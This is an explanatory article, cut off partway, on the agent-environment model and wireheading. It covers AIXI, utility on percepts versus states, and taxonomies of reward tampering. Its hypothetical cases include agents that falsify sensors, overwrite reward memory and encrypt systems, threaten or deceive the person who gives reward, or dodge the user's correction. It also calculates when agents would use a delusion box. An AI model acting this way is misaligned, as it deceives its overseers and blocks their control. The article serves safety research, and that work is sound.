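# The agent-environment model of perception, action and utility, and what it shows about wireheading

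## What is the agent-environment model?

The agent-environment model is a mathematical description of an agent that acts on its environment, receives information from it, and prefers some courses of events to others. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, and the agent can be a chess program, a robot, an animal or a person. The model comes from cybernetics and decision theory. Theorists of artificial intelligence use it because it does not specify how the agent works inside, so a theorem about agents that maximise a certain quantity holds for any machine that does so, however it is built.

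One use of the model is to study wireheading. An agent wireheads when it raises its score by interfering with the process that produces the score, instead of doing the task the score should measure. The idea goes back to an experiment on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation of the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that the experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will even choose such stimulation over food and water. The name comes from Larry Niven's science fiction stories, starting with "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), in which a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the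 pleasure centre, and most wireheads die because they neglect everything else.

### Actions, percepts and histories

Time in the model runs in separate steps. At step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to the environment, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which is whatever reaches the agent at that step, such as a camera image, a line of text or a sensor reading. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) set out the notation that has become standard for agents of this general kind in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts.

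For example, a cleaning robot might have two actions, cleaning the room and covering its own dirt sensor. Its percept is the sensor's reading, either "clean" or "dirty".

A history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time:

h = a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ

Adding letters extends the history, so ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hae is ha followed by the percept e. A policy π gives the next action for every history, written π(h) = a. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each possible history. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* fills in the first rows of such a table for a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, and notes that the complete table is infinite unless the sequences are limited in length. The chapter therefore distinguishes the table, a mathematical object, from the program that produces the same behaviour on a physical machine.

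A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so learning does not change an agent's policy. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, a common learning algorithm. A Q-learning agent's response to a given situation changes with experience, but the rule that maps experience to response stays the same. Self-modification differs because an action replaces that rule.

The environment determines the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. This probability may depend on anything in the history, however long ago it happened. Much of machine learning makes the simpler assumption that only the current state matters. The agent usually doesn't know these probabilities. Instead it has a belief, ρ, where ρ(e | ha) is the probability it gives to the percept e after the history h and the action a. Suppose that the room is dirty, that cleaning succeeds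 four times in five, and that a covered sensor always reads "clean". A robot with a correct belief then gives the percept "clean" a probability of 0.8 if it cleans and 1 if it covers the sensor.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, depicts the agent and environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other can't access. This is a strong assumption, and a physical robot violates it because its memory and processor are physical objects in its environment.

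### Utility, value and the choice of an action

Preferences enter through a utility function u, which gives each history a number, usually between 0 and 1. It is not obvious that a single number can carry everything an agent might care about, particularly when outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, restates their theorem for artificial agents. It concerns preferences among lotteries, that is, sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it needs four conditions:

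- The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- A preference between two lotteries survives when one mixes the same third lottery into both.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value puts the lotteries in the same order.

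Each step has a utility, and the agent maximises the total. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later utility, so one unit n steps from now counts as γⁿ. Hibbard compares this to money, where a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because it can earn interest. Discounting keeps the total at or below 1/(1−γ), even if the future has no end, and determines how far ahead the agent effectively plans. With γ = 0.9, everything beyond the next 44 steps carries less than one per cent of the total weight.

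The value of an action is the expected discounted total that follows from it. In symbols, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(ha) = Σₑ ρ(e | ha) · [ u(hae) + γ · V(hae) ]

The sum runs over all percepts e that might come next. For each of them the agent adds the utility of the resulting history to the discounted value of carrying on from there, and weights the result by the probability of the percept. The term V is the value of a history, on the assumption that the agent makes the best choice at every later step as well:

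V(h) = maxₐ Q(ha)

The rule for choosing an action is then to take the one with the highest Q:

π(h) = argmaxₐ Q(ha)

To evaluate some other policy, which need not be the best, one puts the action that this policy prescribes in place of the maximum.

Each V contains further Qs, and each Q contains further Vs, so the calculation branches like the analysis of a chess game in which the environment makes every second move. Written out in full, it alternates between a maximum over actions and a sum over percepts. The order matters because the agent picks its second action only after it has received the first percept and can adapt to it. The agent also has to look beyond the next step. Hutter observes that if a chess-playing agent is rewarded only for winning at the end of the game, it will play very badly if it maximises just the next reward.

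### Rewards as a special case, and AIXI

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour. The model covers this as a special case. The percept becomes a pair of an observation and a reward, e = (o, r), and the utility of a history is the last reward in it:

u(h) = rₜ

The rest of the rule stays the same, and value becomes the expected discounted sum of future rewards. Hutter introduces the reward because people will eventually be the environment of such a machine, and they want a way to tell it what is good and what is wrong. In Hibbard's example, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, the reward was the game score. In both cases the reward reaches the agent as part of the percept, so it is produced by the environment, which the agent's actions can change.

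AIXI is the ideal agent of this type. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter asked how an agent should maximise reward if it knows nothing about its environment beforehand. His solution treats every program that could turn the agent's actions into percepts as a hypothesis about the environment. A program ℓ bits long starts with the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. Programs that contradict the history are discarded. The rest supply the belief ρ, to which AIXI applies the rule above. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under the same weights, although AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment. AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on those weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive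 Intelligence* (2025) cites a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. With this prior, the agent may never come to act optimally. AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it exactly. Its hypotheses are all computable, so it is not among them and cannot consider itself part of the world it acts on. Theorists use AIXI as a limiting case to find out what a very capable reward maximiser would do.

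AIXI plans with an explicit model of its environment, but the agent-environment model does not require this. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, constructed an agent that uses its history to predict the total reward following each possible action, without predicting the percepts in between. It takes the action with the highest predicted total, except when it occasionally explores at random. They proved that its performance gets arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if its hypotheses include the correct one. Arguments about which behaviour maximises reward are therefore also relevant to agents without a world model, at least in the limit.

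### Utility of percepts, of histories and of states

Under these definitions, the designer chooses whether the utility function depends on the percepts alone, on the whole history of percepts and actions, or on the state of the world. Almost every later result on wireheading depends on this choice.

Reinforcement learning assigns utility to percepts. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares AIXI to an agent in front of a screen that shows bars. The agent wants the bars to be as high as possible and doesn't connect them with anything else in the world. If the reward comes whenever a man named Bob pushes a button, a sufficiently capable agent can get it by doing what Bob wants, but also by threatening him, deceiving him or having somebody else take his place. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, raised the same question about a robot with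 AIXI as its brain and listed threats against the teacher among the possibilities. He answered "likely no" to whether the robot would hack its reward system, because he expected that this would kill the robot and that the long-term reward would be small.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) includes a calculation that shows how such a deterrent would work. In its "perilous" environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the agent receives the reward. With a weight of ½ on the first step, ¼ on the second and so on, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of only ⅔. A reward maximiser will therefore pass up a larger reward if pursuing it is too likely to end the interaction. This deterrent depends entirely on the risk, so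 it is absent where an agent can falsify its reward and keep itself running.

Utility on whole histories is more general, because the designer can make it depend on the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of utility functions over plain rewards, since a utility function can assign different values to a good reading that the agent earned and one it manufactured. Hibbard also considers histories the natural domain, because an agent has no information about outcomes beyond what it has done and received. With this added freedom, however, a best policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter show that one does exist if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. In their counterexample, an agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t at the first step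 t at which it takes a certain action. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but waiting forever gives none, so there is no best policy.

Utility on states comes closest to what people usually mean by a task. *Intelligent Agents* insists on it when it defines success: if the agent's own opinion of its performance were the measure, the agent could be perfectly rational "simply by deluding itself that its performance was perfect". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the difference into symbols. A principal, for instance a chess judge, looks at the state s of the world and issues the reward u*(s). This is the intended reward, and the agent never receives it directly. What arrives is the observed reward

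r = dₛ(u*(s))

where the function dₛ stands for whatever the world, in its present state, does to the signal on the way. As long as nobody has interfered, dₛ changes nothing. Once the agent has altered its reward sensor so that it always reports 1, dₛ turns every intended reward into 1.

An agent cannot see the states its utility function is defined on, so it has to infer them from its history. The utility function affects what the agent does only through that inference. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) is an early proposal for building the inference into the agent. The designer also has more work to do, because a utility function has to be ready in advance, whereas a person who hands out rewards can judge each case as it comes up. Heinisch says that describing the valued patterns in the world beforehand is strictly harder, but strictly safer for those who manage it.

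### The cleaning robot in numbers

Suppose the room is dirty and the sensor is accurate unless the robot covers it. The robot has one step, in which it can either clean the room or cover the sensor. Cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8. Covering the sensor guarantees that it reads "clean" but leaves the room dirty.

If utility is 1 for the reading "clean" and 0 for "dirty", cleaning is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8 and covering is worth 1, so the rule selects covering. If utility is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, cleaning is still worth 0.8, but covering is worth 0. A utility function on histories can produce the same ranking as one on states, for instance by giving 1 only if the sensor reads "clean" and the robot has never covered it.

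| Utility depends on | Cleaning | Covering the sensor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the percept | 0.8 | 1 | cover |
| the history, with covering ruled out | 0.8 | 0 | clean |
| the state of the room | 0.8 | 0 | clean |

The two lower rows agree only because covering the sensor is the robot's only trick. If it could also park with its sensor facing a spotless corner, the utility function on histories would assign that the full 1 until the designer thought to add parking to the list. The utility in the other row depends on whether the room is clean, regardless of where the sensor points.

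A robot with utility on percepts still prefers to cover its sensor when it acts over many steps. Suppose dirt returns after every step, a cover stays on once it is there, and γ is 0.9. If the robot covers its sensor at once, it perceives "clean" at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cleaning at every step is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Cleaning once and then covering the sensor is worth 0.8 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.8, which is 0.2 less than covering it at once. With utility on the state of the room, cleaning at every step is worth 8 and is the best available policy. Covering the sensor first and cleaning from then on is worth 0.9 · 8 = 7.2, if the robot cleans just as well with its sensor covered.

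The result depends on what the robot believes. In the one-step case, a robot with utility on percepts would clean if it gave the cover only a 70 per cent chance of working. The rule selects covering even when it is only slightly better than cleaning. If engineers raised the success rate of cleaning from 0.8 to 0.99, a robot with utility on percepts and a correct belief would still cover its sensor.

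## At which points can an agent interfere with its own score?

A cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor interferes at one point on a longer path. Dirt on the floor affects the sensor, the sensor sends a reading to a program, the program turns the reading into a reward, and the reward goes to the part of the robot that chooses actions. The robot can break the connection between the dirt and the number at any of these places. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe the path with two functions, which look like this if one ignores random sensor errors:

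oₜ = Oₜ(sₜ)

rₜ = Rₜ(oₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the room and oₜ is the sensor's reading. The observation function Oₜ describes how the sensor works, and the reward function Rₜ is the program that converts readings into rewards. Both functions have a time index because they can change between steps, including through the robot's own actions. The sensor, its reading, the reward program and the reward are therefore four separate targets.

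### From the floor to the reward

The designer wants the robot to affect the room, but the reward program may reward the wrong thing about the room. Suppose it gives one point for every load of dirt the robot picks up. The robot can then empty its bag onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dirt again. The sensor and the program work as designed, but the fault lies in the rule. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent similarly went round in a small circle, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also cites an agent in the game RoadRunner that preferred to die at the end of the first level rather than play the harder second one.

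The robot can replace the sensor's reading by feeding the signal "clean" into the cable, or it can recalibrate the sensor so that every floor registers as clean. Everitt and Hutter's list of hypothetical cases includes a surveillance system that gets more reward when it sees less crime and short-circuits its cameras. They separately list a vacuum robot that gets a misleading reading without modifying anything, by pointing its sensor only at a clean part of the room.

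The cover on the lens is harder to classify because a modeller could count it as part of the state, since it is an object in the room, or as part of the sensor. Majha and colleagues call this a difficult modelling choice. They loosely treat whatever directly affects the sensors as part of the observation, so the cover is grouped with the sensor.

Covering the sensor raises the robot's score only if the reward program uses that sensor. If the program uses a ceiling camera instead, the robot gains nothing by blinding itself and would have to tamper with the camera. Many models of partially observed environments compute the reward directly from the state, which gives the robot no reason to falsify a reading. Under both taxonomies, this assumption fails for physical machines, because their reward always depends on some observation of the state.

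Further along, the robot can replace the reward program with one that returns 1 for every reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its score directly. A robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update.

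The robot can also overwrite the number the program produces, without changing the program. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in the computer's memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward. The administrator raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then encrypts the system with its own key so that nothing can lower it again. Overwriting a reward affects only the current time step, whereas a rewritten reward function can keep producing high rewards.

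Majha and colleagues tested four of these possibilities with AIXIjs, a simulation in which an approximation of AIXI moves around a small grid containing a reward dispenser and a blue tile. Depending on the version, stepping on the tile changed the reward, the reward function, the observations or the observation function. In the first version, it raised the reward to about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. Because the experimenters built the tile and its effect into the simulation, the results are evidence about what a planner chooses once it can foresee the effect of tampering. They don't show whether an agent would discover such an opportunity in a world where nobody had built one in.

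### Inside the agent, and the person who judges it

Instead of receiving a reward from outside, an agent can store a utility function and apply it to its own record of what has happened. Heinisch points out that a working program has to fetch the function and the record from separate places in memory, and that an agent could alter either. The cleaning robot could rewrite its utility function so that every history scores 1, or it could falsify the record. A reinforcement learner's utility function is "the last reward", and this function stays the same when the learner rewrites its reward program.

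The designer might instead base the reward on what the robot believes about the room:

rₜ = Rₜ(bₜ)

where bₜ is the robot's belief about the current state, which an update rule Bₜ computes from past actions and readings. Covering the sensor no longer helps, because a robot that remembers a dirty room and then sees nothing still believes that the room is dirty. But the belief is also data in the robot's memory. The robot could write "the room is clean" into that memory, or replace the update rule with one that takes every reading as evidence of a clean room. Majha and colleagues ask whether perfect Bayesian updating would rule this out, and leave the question open. Their example is a robot that updates perfectly and can still edit the memory address where it keeps the result.

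If the owner rewards the robot with a remote control, the owner's eyes and judgement become part of the scoring mechanism. The robot can sweep dirt under the rug, put pressure on the owner or take the remote. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, the remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal through an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. They also list a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it appeared to a human observer to be holding it. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives similar examples for a machine that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The machine could make a cheap fake, take control of the reward button, or change how pressing the button affects its percept.

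People often give feedback to train a reward function instead of handing out each reward themselves, so an agent can also interfere with the training data. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city management system that learns what residents want from a web form and starts using the form to approve its own actions. Genuine feedback can also mislead. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils could ask its supervisor a leading question that will predictably get the answer "paper clips".

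### Gaming and tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward function as it stands, from reward tampering, which inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward. A robot that vacuums the same dirt twice is gaming its reward, because it leaves the scoring mechanism intact. They divide tampering by its target. Reward function tampering changes the function itself, and input tampering changes the information the function receives about the world. Tampering with the feedback that trains a reward function counts as reward function tampering, because it changes the resulting function.

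The word "inappropriately" needs a standard. Everitt and colleagues observe that a designer always assumes certain conditions under which the implemented reward function will match the intended one, or eventually come to match it. An agent tampers with the function if it influences it by making one of these conditions fail. In their example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area and receives

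Rₜ = θ_d · (diamonds in the area) + θ_r · (rocks in the area)

The task is to collect diamonds, but the two reward parameters start with the wrong values, so rocks earn reward and diamonds do not. A user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also switch each parameter between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The designer requires the agent to stay off these tiles and not to walk around the user. Avoiding the user counts as tampering, even though the agent does not change the reward function, because it keeps the user from correcting the faulty function.

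*Clarifying wireheading terminology* makes similar divisions and adds the conditions under which each problem can occur. Gaming can occur even if the agent is completely separate from its environment. Input tampering is possible when the reward function cannot observe the full state. An agent can change the reward function or the reward signal only if it is physically part of the world it acts on. The post reserves "wireheading" for tampering with the signal, for example by setting the memory register that holds the reward.

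### What counts as wireheading

Heinisch proposed a much broader definition of wireheading in 2012. Under this definition, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated on reality, and a substitute utility, calculated on its model of reality. An agent wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for such gaps. The definition covers rats with electrodes, people on heroin and a machine that sets its own utility function to the maximum. It also covers a robot that vacuums the same dirt twice, because the number of loads it collects is a substitute for a clean room.

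Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) rejects Heinisch's definition as too general, because it would include nearly every case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one once somebody optimises for it. Armstrong considers a weather-controlling AI rewarded for raising air pressure. If it rewrites its reward counter, takes over the world's barometers or builds a small pressurised dome around each of them, it is clearly wireheading. It could also fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would actually raise the pressure. Armstrong regards this as a failure of alignment but doubts that it is wireheading.

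He also criticises what he calls prescriptivist definitions, including some of his own. These set up a specific situation, often with a causal diagram, and define wireheading as violating one assumption in it, for example by changing a measured value without changing the thing it measures. Such a definition is correct for its own situation but misses other cases. The one in this example applies to the robot that covers its sensor but not to a robot that rewrites its reward program, because the sensor reading stays accurate.

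Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating a "narrow measurement channel", instead of moving towards a goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal it was meant to measure. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. This definition has no sharp boundary. If the domes around the barometers grow and merge until one dome encloses the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of raising the air pressure. A reader objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may make borderline cases rare, but it does not settle how to classify them. Armstrong thinks the CoastRunners boat is probably not wireheading, because driving around and hitting targets is most of the game. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent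 earned its score that way in a small corner of a city-building game.

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, not for an agent rewriting its own utility function. This distinction affects what their results cover. They describe a chess-playing agent that has no reason to change its utility function, because its future self would then play worse. The same agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

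Tim Tyler suggested in 2011 using "utility counterfeiting" as the umbrella term, keeping "the wirehead problem" for agents that obtain utility directly, and calling the manipulation of sensory inputs "the pornography problem". Hibbard (2013), however, counts that manipulation as wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he considers a reinforcement learner that uses a delusion box, a device that falsifies the agent's percepts, to be precisely analogous to the rat pressing its lever.

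The table applies these definitions to the cleaning robot. The last column describes the robot that empties its bag and vacuums up the same dirt again.

| Definition | Covered sensor | Rewritten reward program | Rewritten utility function | Badly written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinisch | wireheading | wireheading | wireheading | wireheading |
| Changing the reading without changing the dirt | wireheading | no | no | no |
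| Armstrong | wireheading | wireheading | wireheading, if the function counts as a measurement channel | probably not |
| Everitt and colleagues on reward tampering | input tampering | function tampering | function tampering, if it serves as the reward function | gaming |
| Everitt and colleagues on self-modification | wireheading | wireheading | self-modification | no |
| Tyler | counterfeiting, but not wireheading | wireheading | wireheading | unclear |
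| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | input tampering | function tampering | not in the scheme | specification gaming |

The distinction between the two middle columns can depend on how the agent is modelled. In a real robot, the reward program and the planning program may run on the same chip. Rewriting the reward program is wireheading under the 2016 definition if the modeller treats that program as part of the environment, but self-modification if the modeller treats it as the robot's utility function.

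Wireheading and other forms of reward hacking can need different fixes, as the cleaning robot shows. A rule that gives 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one stops the robot from recycling dirt, but the program still has to use a sensor to check whether the floor is clean, and the robot can cover it. A sensor that nobody can cover or falsify prevents that, but the robot can still recycle dirt if the rule counts loads of dirt. One reader of Armstrong's post saw little point in separating wireheading from other reward hacking, because a reward function that matches the real goal would cure them all. The robot is a counterexample, since it can still cover the sensor under such a function.

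### Judging by the designer's intentions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more basic objection to Heinisch's account. When people wirehead, one part of the personality gets what it wants at the expense of the others. A machine that maximises its reward signal has no such internal conflict. It does exactly what it is defined to do, and we can call it wireheaded only by the standard of what its programmers intended.

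The cleaning robot whose utility depends on its sensor's reading supports him. Covering the sensor is a mistake only when judged against the intended reward, which is not part of the robot's belief, utility function or decision rule.

Armstrong, in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), describes an AI that gets its reward when a person presses a button, and that tricks the person into pressing it. Whether this is wireheading depends on what the developers intended. If the person is a tester who should press the button only when the AI behaves well, it is wireheading. If the person is a meddlesome inspector and the developers want the button pressed so that he will leave, the AI has done what they wanted. Heinisch's "true utility" raises the same difficulty for creatures that nobody designed. Asked whether people who drink diet soda or use birth control are wireheads, Heinisch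 replied that they are if they consider genetic fitness their true utility function.

A formal definition therefore needs an intended utility function u* in addition to the agent's own function u. Everitt and Hutter include both in an inequality. In simplified notation, for an agent acting in the real environment,

E[u*] ≥ E[u] − E|u − u*|

The left side is the agent's expected usefulness to its designer. The first term on the right is how well the agent does by its own standard, and the last is misalignment, the expected gap between the two standards. The paper first puts both functions on a common scale and evaluates u* as well as the agent's history allows. Take one step of the cleaning robot, with utilities between 0 and 1. If the robot covers its sensor, it scores 1 by its own standard, but the gap is also 1, so the bound is 1 − 1 = 0. If it cleans, its reading is accurate, so the gap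 is 0 and the bound is 0.8, the probability that cleaning succeeds.

This measures how far the agent's goal departs from the designer's, but not what caused the departure. A robot that earns the full score of 1 by recycling dirt in a dirty room also gets 1 − 1 = 0. To separate tampering from gaming, the definition must also specify which part of the world is the scoring mechanism and how the agent may influence it. Everitt and colleagues state that their own concept, reward function tampering, therefore cannot be determined from a standard Markov decision process, the usual model with states, actions and rewards. In the diamond example, the parameter tiles are ordinary squares of the grid until somebody interprets them as a reward function.

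Majha and colleagues tried to define vulnerability to wireheading without referring to anyone's intentions. They compare an agent that can influence only the state of the world with one that can also influence its observations, rewards or beliefs. If this extra access changes how the agent behaves, the agent is vulnerable to wireheading. They acknowledge that the definition may wrongly include some welcome behaviour. For example, a robot that wipes dust off its own lens is acting on its observation function, which its owner would want.

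Experimenters can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand which actions count as interference. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives reinforcement learners a tamper action separate from the moves they need for the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement is strictly better for an agent than working on the task, which also requires distinguishing the two from the start. A household robot has no predefined list of interfering actions, so its designer would have to anticipate interference involving objects such as the rug, the remote control and the vinyl records.

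## Which agents would falsify their own percepts?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered whether four kinds of agent would raise their own utility by using a device that rewrites their percepts before they receive them. They concluded that an agent that seeks reward, one that has a goal and one that tries to predict its percepts would all use the device, but that one that seeks knowledge would not do so consistently. All four agents are variations on AIXI. They share a decision rule and have unlimited computing power, and they differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them are as rigorous as theorems with proofs.

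### The delusion box

The model splits the environment in two. The inner environment contains everything the designer cares about, such as the room, the dirt and the sensor. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts:

aₜ = (dₜ, a′ₜ)

Here a′ₜ is an ordinary action, such as cleaning, and dₜ is a program for the box. The inner environment responds to a′ₜ with a percept e′ₜ. The box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

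eₜ = dₜ(e′ₜ)

At the start, the box runs the identity function, which leaves percepts unchanged. The agent can replace it with any function that turns percepts into percepts, such as one that always outputs "clean".

The cover on the cleaning robot's lens is a crude delusion box, since it has only one setting and hides the room. The box in the model can change the reward and leave the rest of the percept alone, so the agent can falsify its score and still see what is going on. The two parts of the action are also independent, so the robot can clean the room and falsify its reading in the same step. The box stands for any mechanism that gives an agent direct control over its inputs. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world is likely to find such a mechanism, because the agent will have much control over its immediate surroundings.

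They make two assumptions that favour the use of the box. First, the inner environment has no access to the program in the box, so it cannot detect or undo the falsification there. Second, a learning agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but it has explored enough to assign as high a probability to the existence of a box as the argument needs.

An agent with a dogmatic prior may explore too little to find a delusion box. *AIXIjs* (2017), which introduced the simulation that Majha and colleagues later used, includes an agent that starts nearly certain that the squares next to it are traps. It expects to lose 5 points per step forever if it enters a trap, but only 1 per step if it waits, so it stays in its corner for the whole run. Such an agent would not find a delusion box on the other side of the grid.

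### Four utility functions

The table gives the definitions, with m standing for a fixed number of steps.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next m, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the percepts so far meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m, all equally |
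| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the one m steps ahead |

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once. In the last row, ρ(h) is the probability of the history h under the agent's initial belief. As in AIXI, each new percept eliminates the programs that contradict it, and the weights of the remaining programs add up to ρ(h). An agent that wants ρ(h) to be small therefore tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

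### The reward-seeking agent

This agent can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on the probability P it assigns to the box existing. Let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. All values below are averages per step.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it does not:

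value of using the box ≥ P · 1

If it does not try, it gets r̄ when the box exists. When there is no box, it gets at most the full reward of 1:

value of not using the box ≤ P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

Using the box is certainly better once the first bound exceeds the second, so once P > P · r̄ + 1 − P. Collecting the terms with P gives P · (2 − r̄) > 1, and therefore

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent must have switched by this point, and it may switch earlier, because both bounds favour honest work. They assume that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work earns the maximum in a world without a box. If honest work is worth r̄ with or without a box, and a failed attempt still earns nothing, the comparison is between P and r̄. The table gives both thresholds.

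| Average honest reward r̄ | P above which the agent must use the box | Threshold if honest work is always worth r̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

The more reward an agent gets from honest work, the surer it must be that the box will work before it switches. But the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work yields less than the maximum reward, so doing well honestly doesn't rule out the switch. The cleaning robot succeeds four times in five, so r̄ = 0.8. It must use the box by P = 0.83, and on the more realistic comparison it switches at 0.8. That is why it kept cleaning when it gave its cover only a 70 per cent chance of working.

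The argument does not depend on the details of AIXI. *Model-based Utility Functions* points out that it holds for any belief ρ, however the agent computes it, even if the agent relies on the single most probable model of its environment instead of a weighted mixture. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would use the box too. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The proof concerns the program's existing utility function, and using the box raises the value of that function.

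Majha and colleagues' simulated agents went to the blue tile if they planned far enough ahead, as the argument predicts. In an earlier demonstration in *AIXIjs*, the agent could plan six steps ahead, and it stopped searching for the reward dispenser as soon as such a tile came within that range. It then overwrote its rewards and did nothing useful afterwards.

Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeking agent differs from a human drug user because it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. It falsifies only the reward and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the percepts themselves, so they lose their information about the world, and in this respect they are closer to human drug users.

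### The goal-seeking agent

Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to get three "clean" readings in a row, and the room needs seven steps of cleaning before the first of them. The honest route then takes 10 steps, while the box can produce the readings in 3. Each step of delay halves the utility, so success is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, by the honest route. With the box it is worth 2⁻³, or 0.125, provided that the box exists. The agent will use the box once

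P · 2⁻³ > 2⁻¹⁰

which means P > 2⁻⁷ = 1/128. A probability of 0.8 per cent is enough. In general the threshold is 2^(k − l) for a delusion of k steps and an honest route of l steps. If the honest route is just as short as the delusion, the threshold is 1 and the box offers no advantage. One extra step of honest work brings it down to ½.

The threshold is so low mainly because the agent is so impatient. If each step of delay reduced the utility by 10 per cent instead of half, the robot would need P > 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. It would still use the box if it became confident enough that the box existed, but a vague suspicion would no longer be enough.

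Critics objected to the definition of the goal more than to the calculation. The function that determines whether the agent has succeeded takes only percepts as input. One critic called this a "perverse" use of the term "goal-seeking agent", because people who give a machine a goal, such as cleaning a room, usually mean a result in the world and not a pattern in its sensory data.

An agent can calculate utility only from its percepts and its internal state, but this does not justify the definition. The general framework that Ring and Orseau use also allows utility functions on whole histories, which can deny credit for falsified readings because the history includes every program the robot has sent to the box. Their result therefore applies to an agent whose test of success ignores how the percepts came about, such as a game-playing program that checks only whether its screen shows a win.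 It does not show that every agent with a goal would delude itself, and an agent that applies its goal to a model of the world needs a separate analysis.

### The prediction-seeking agent

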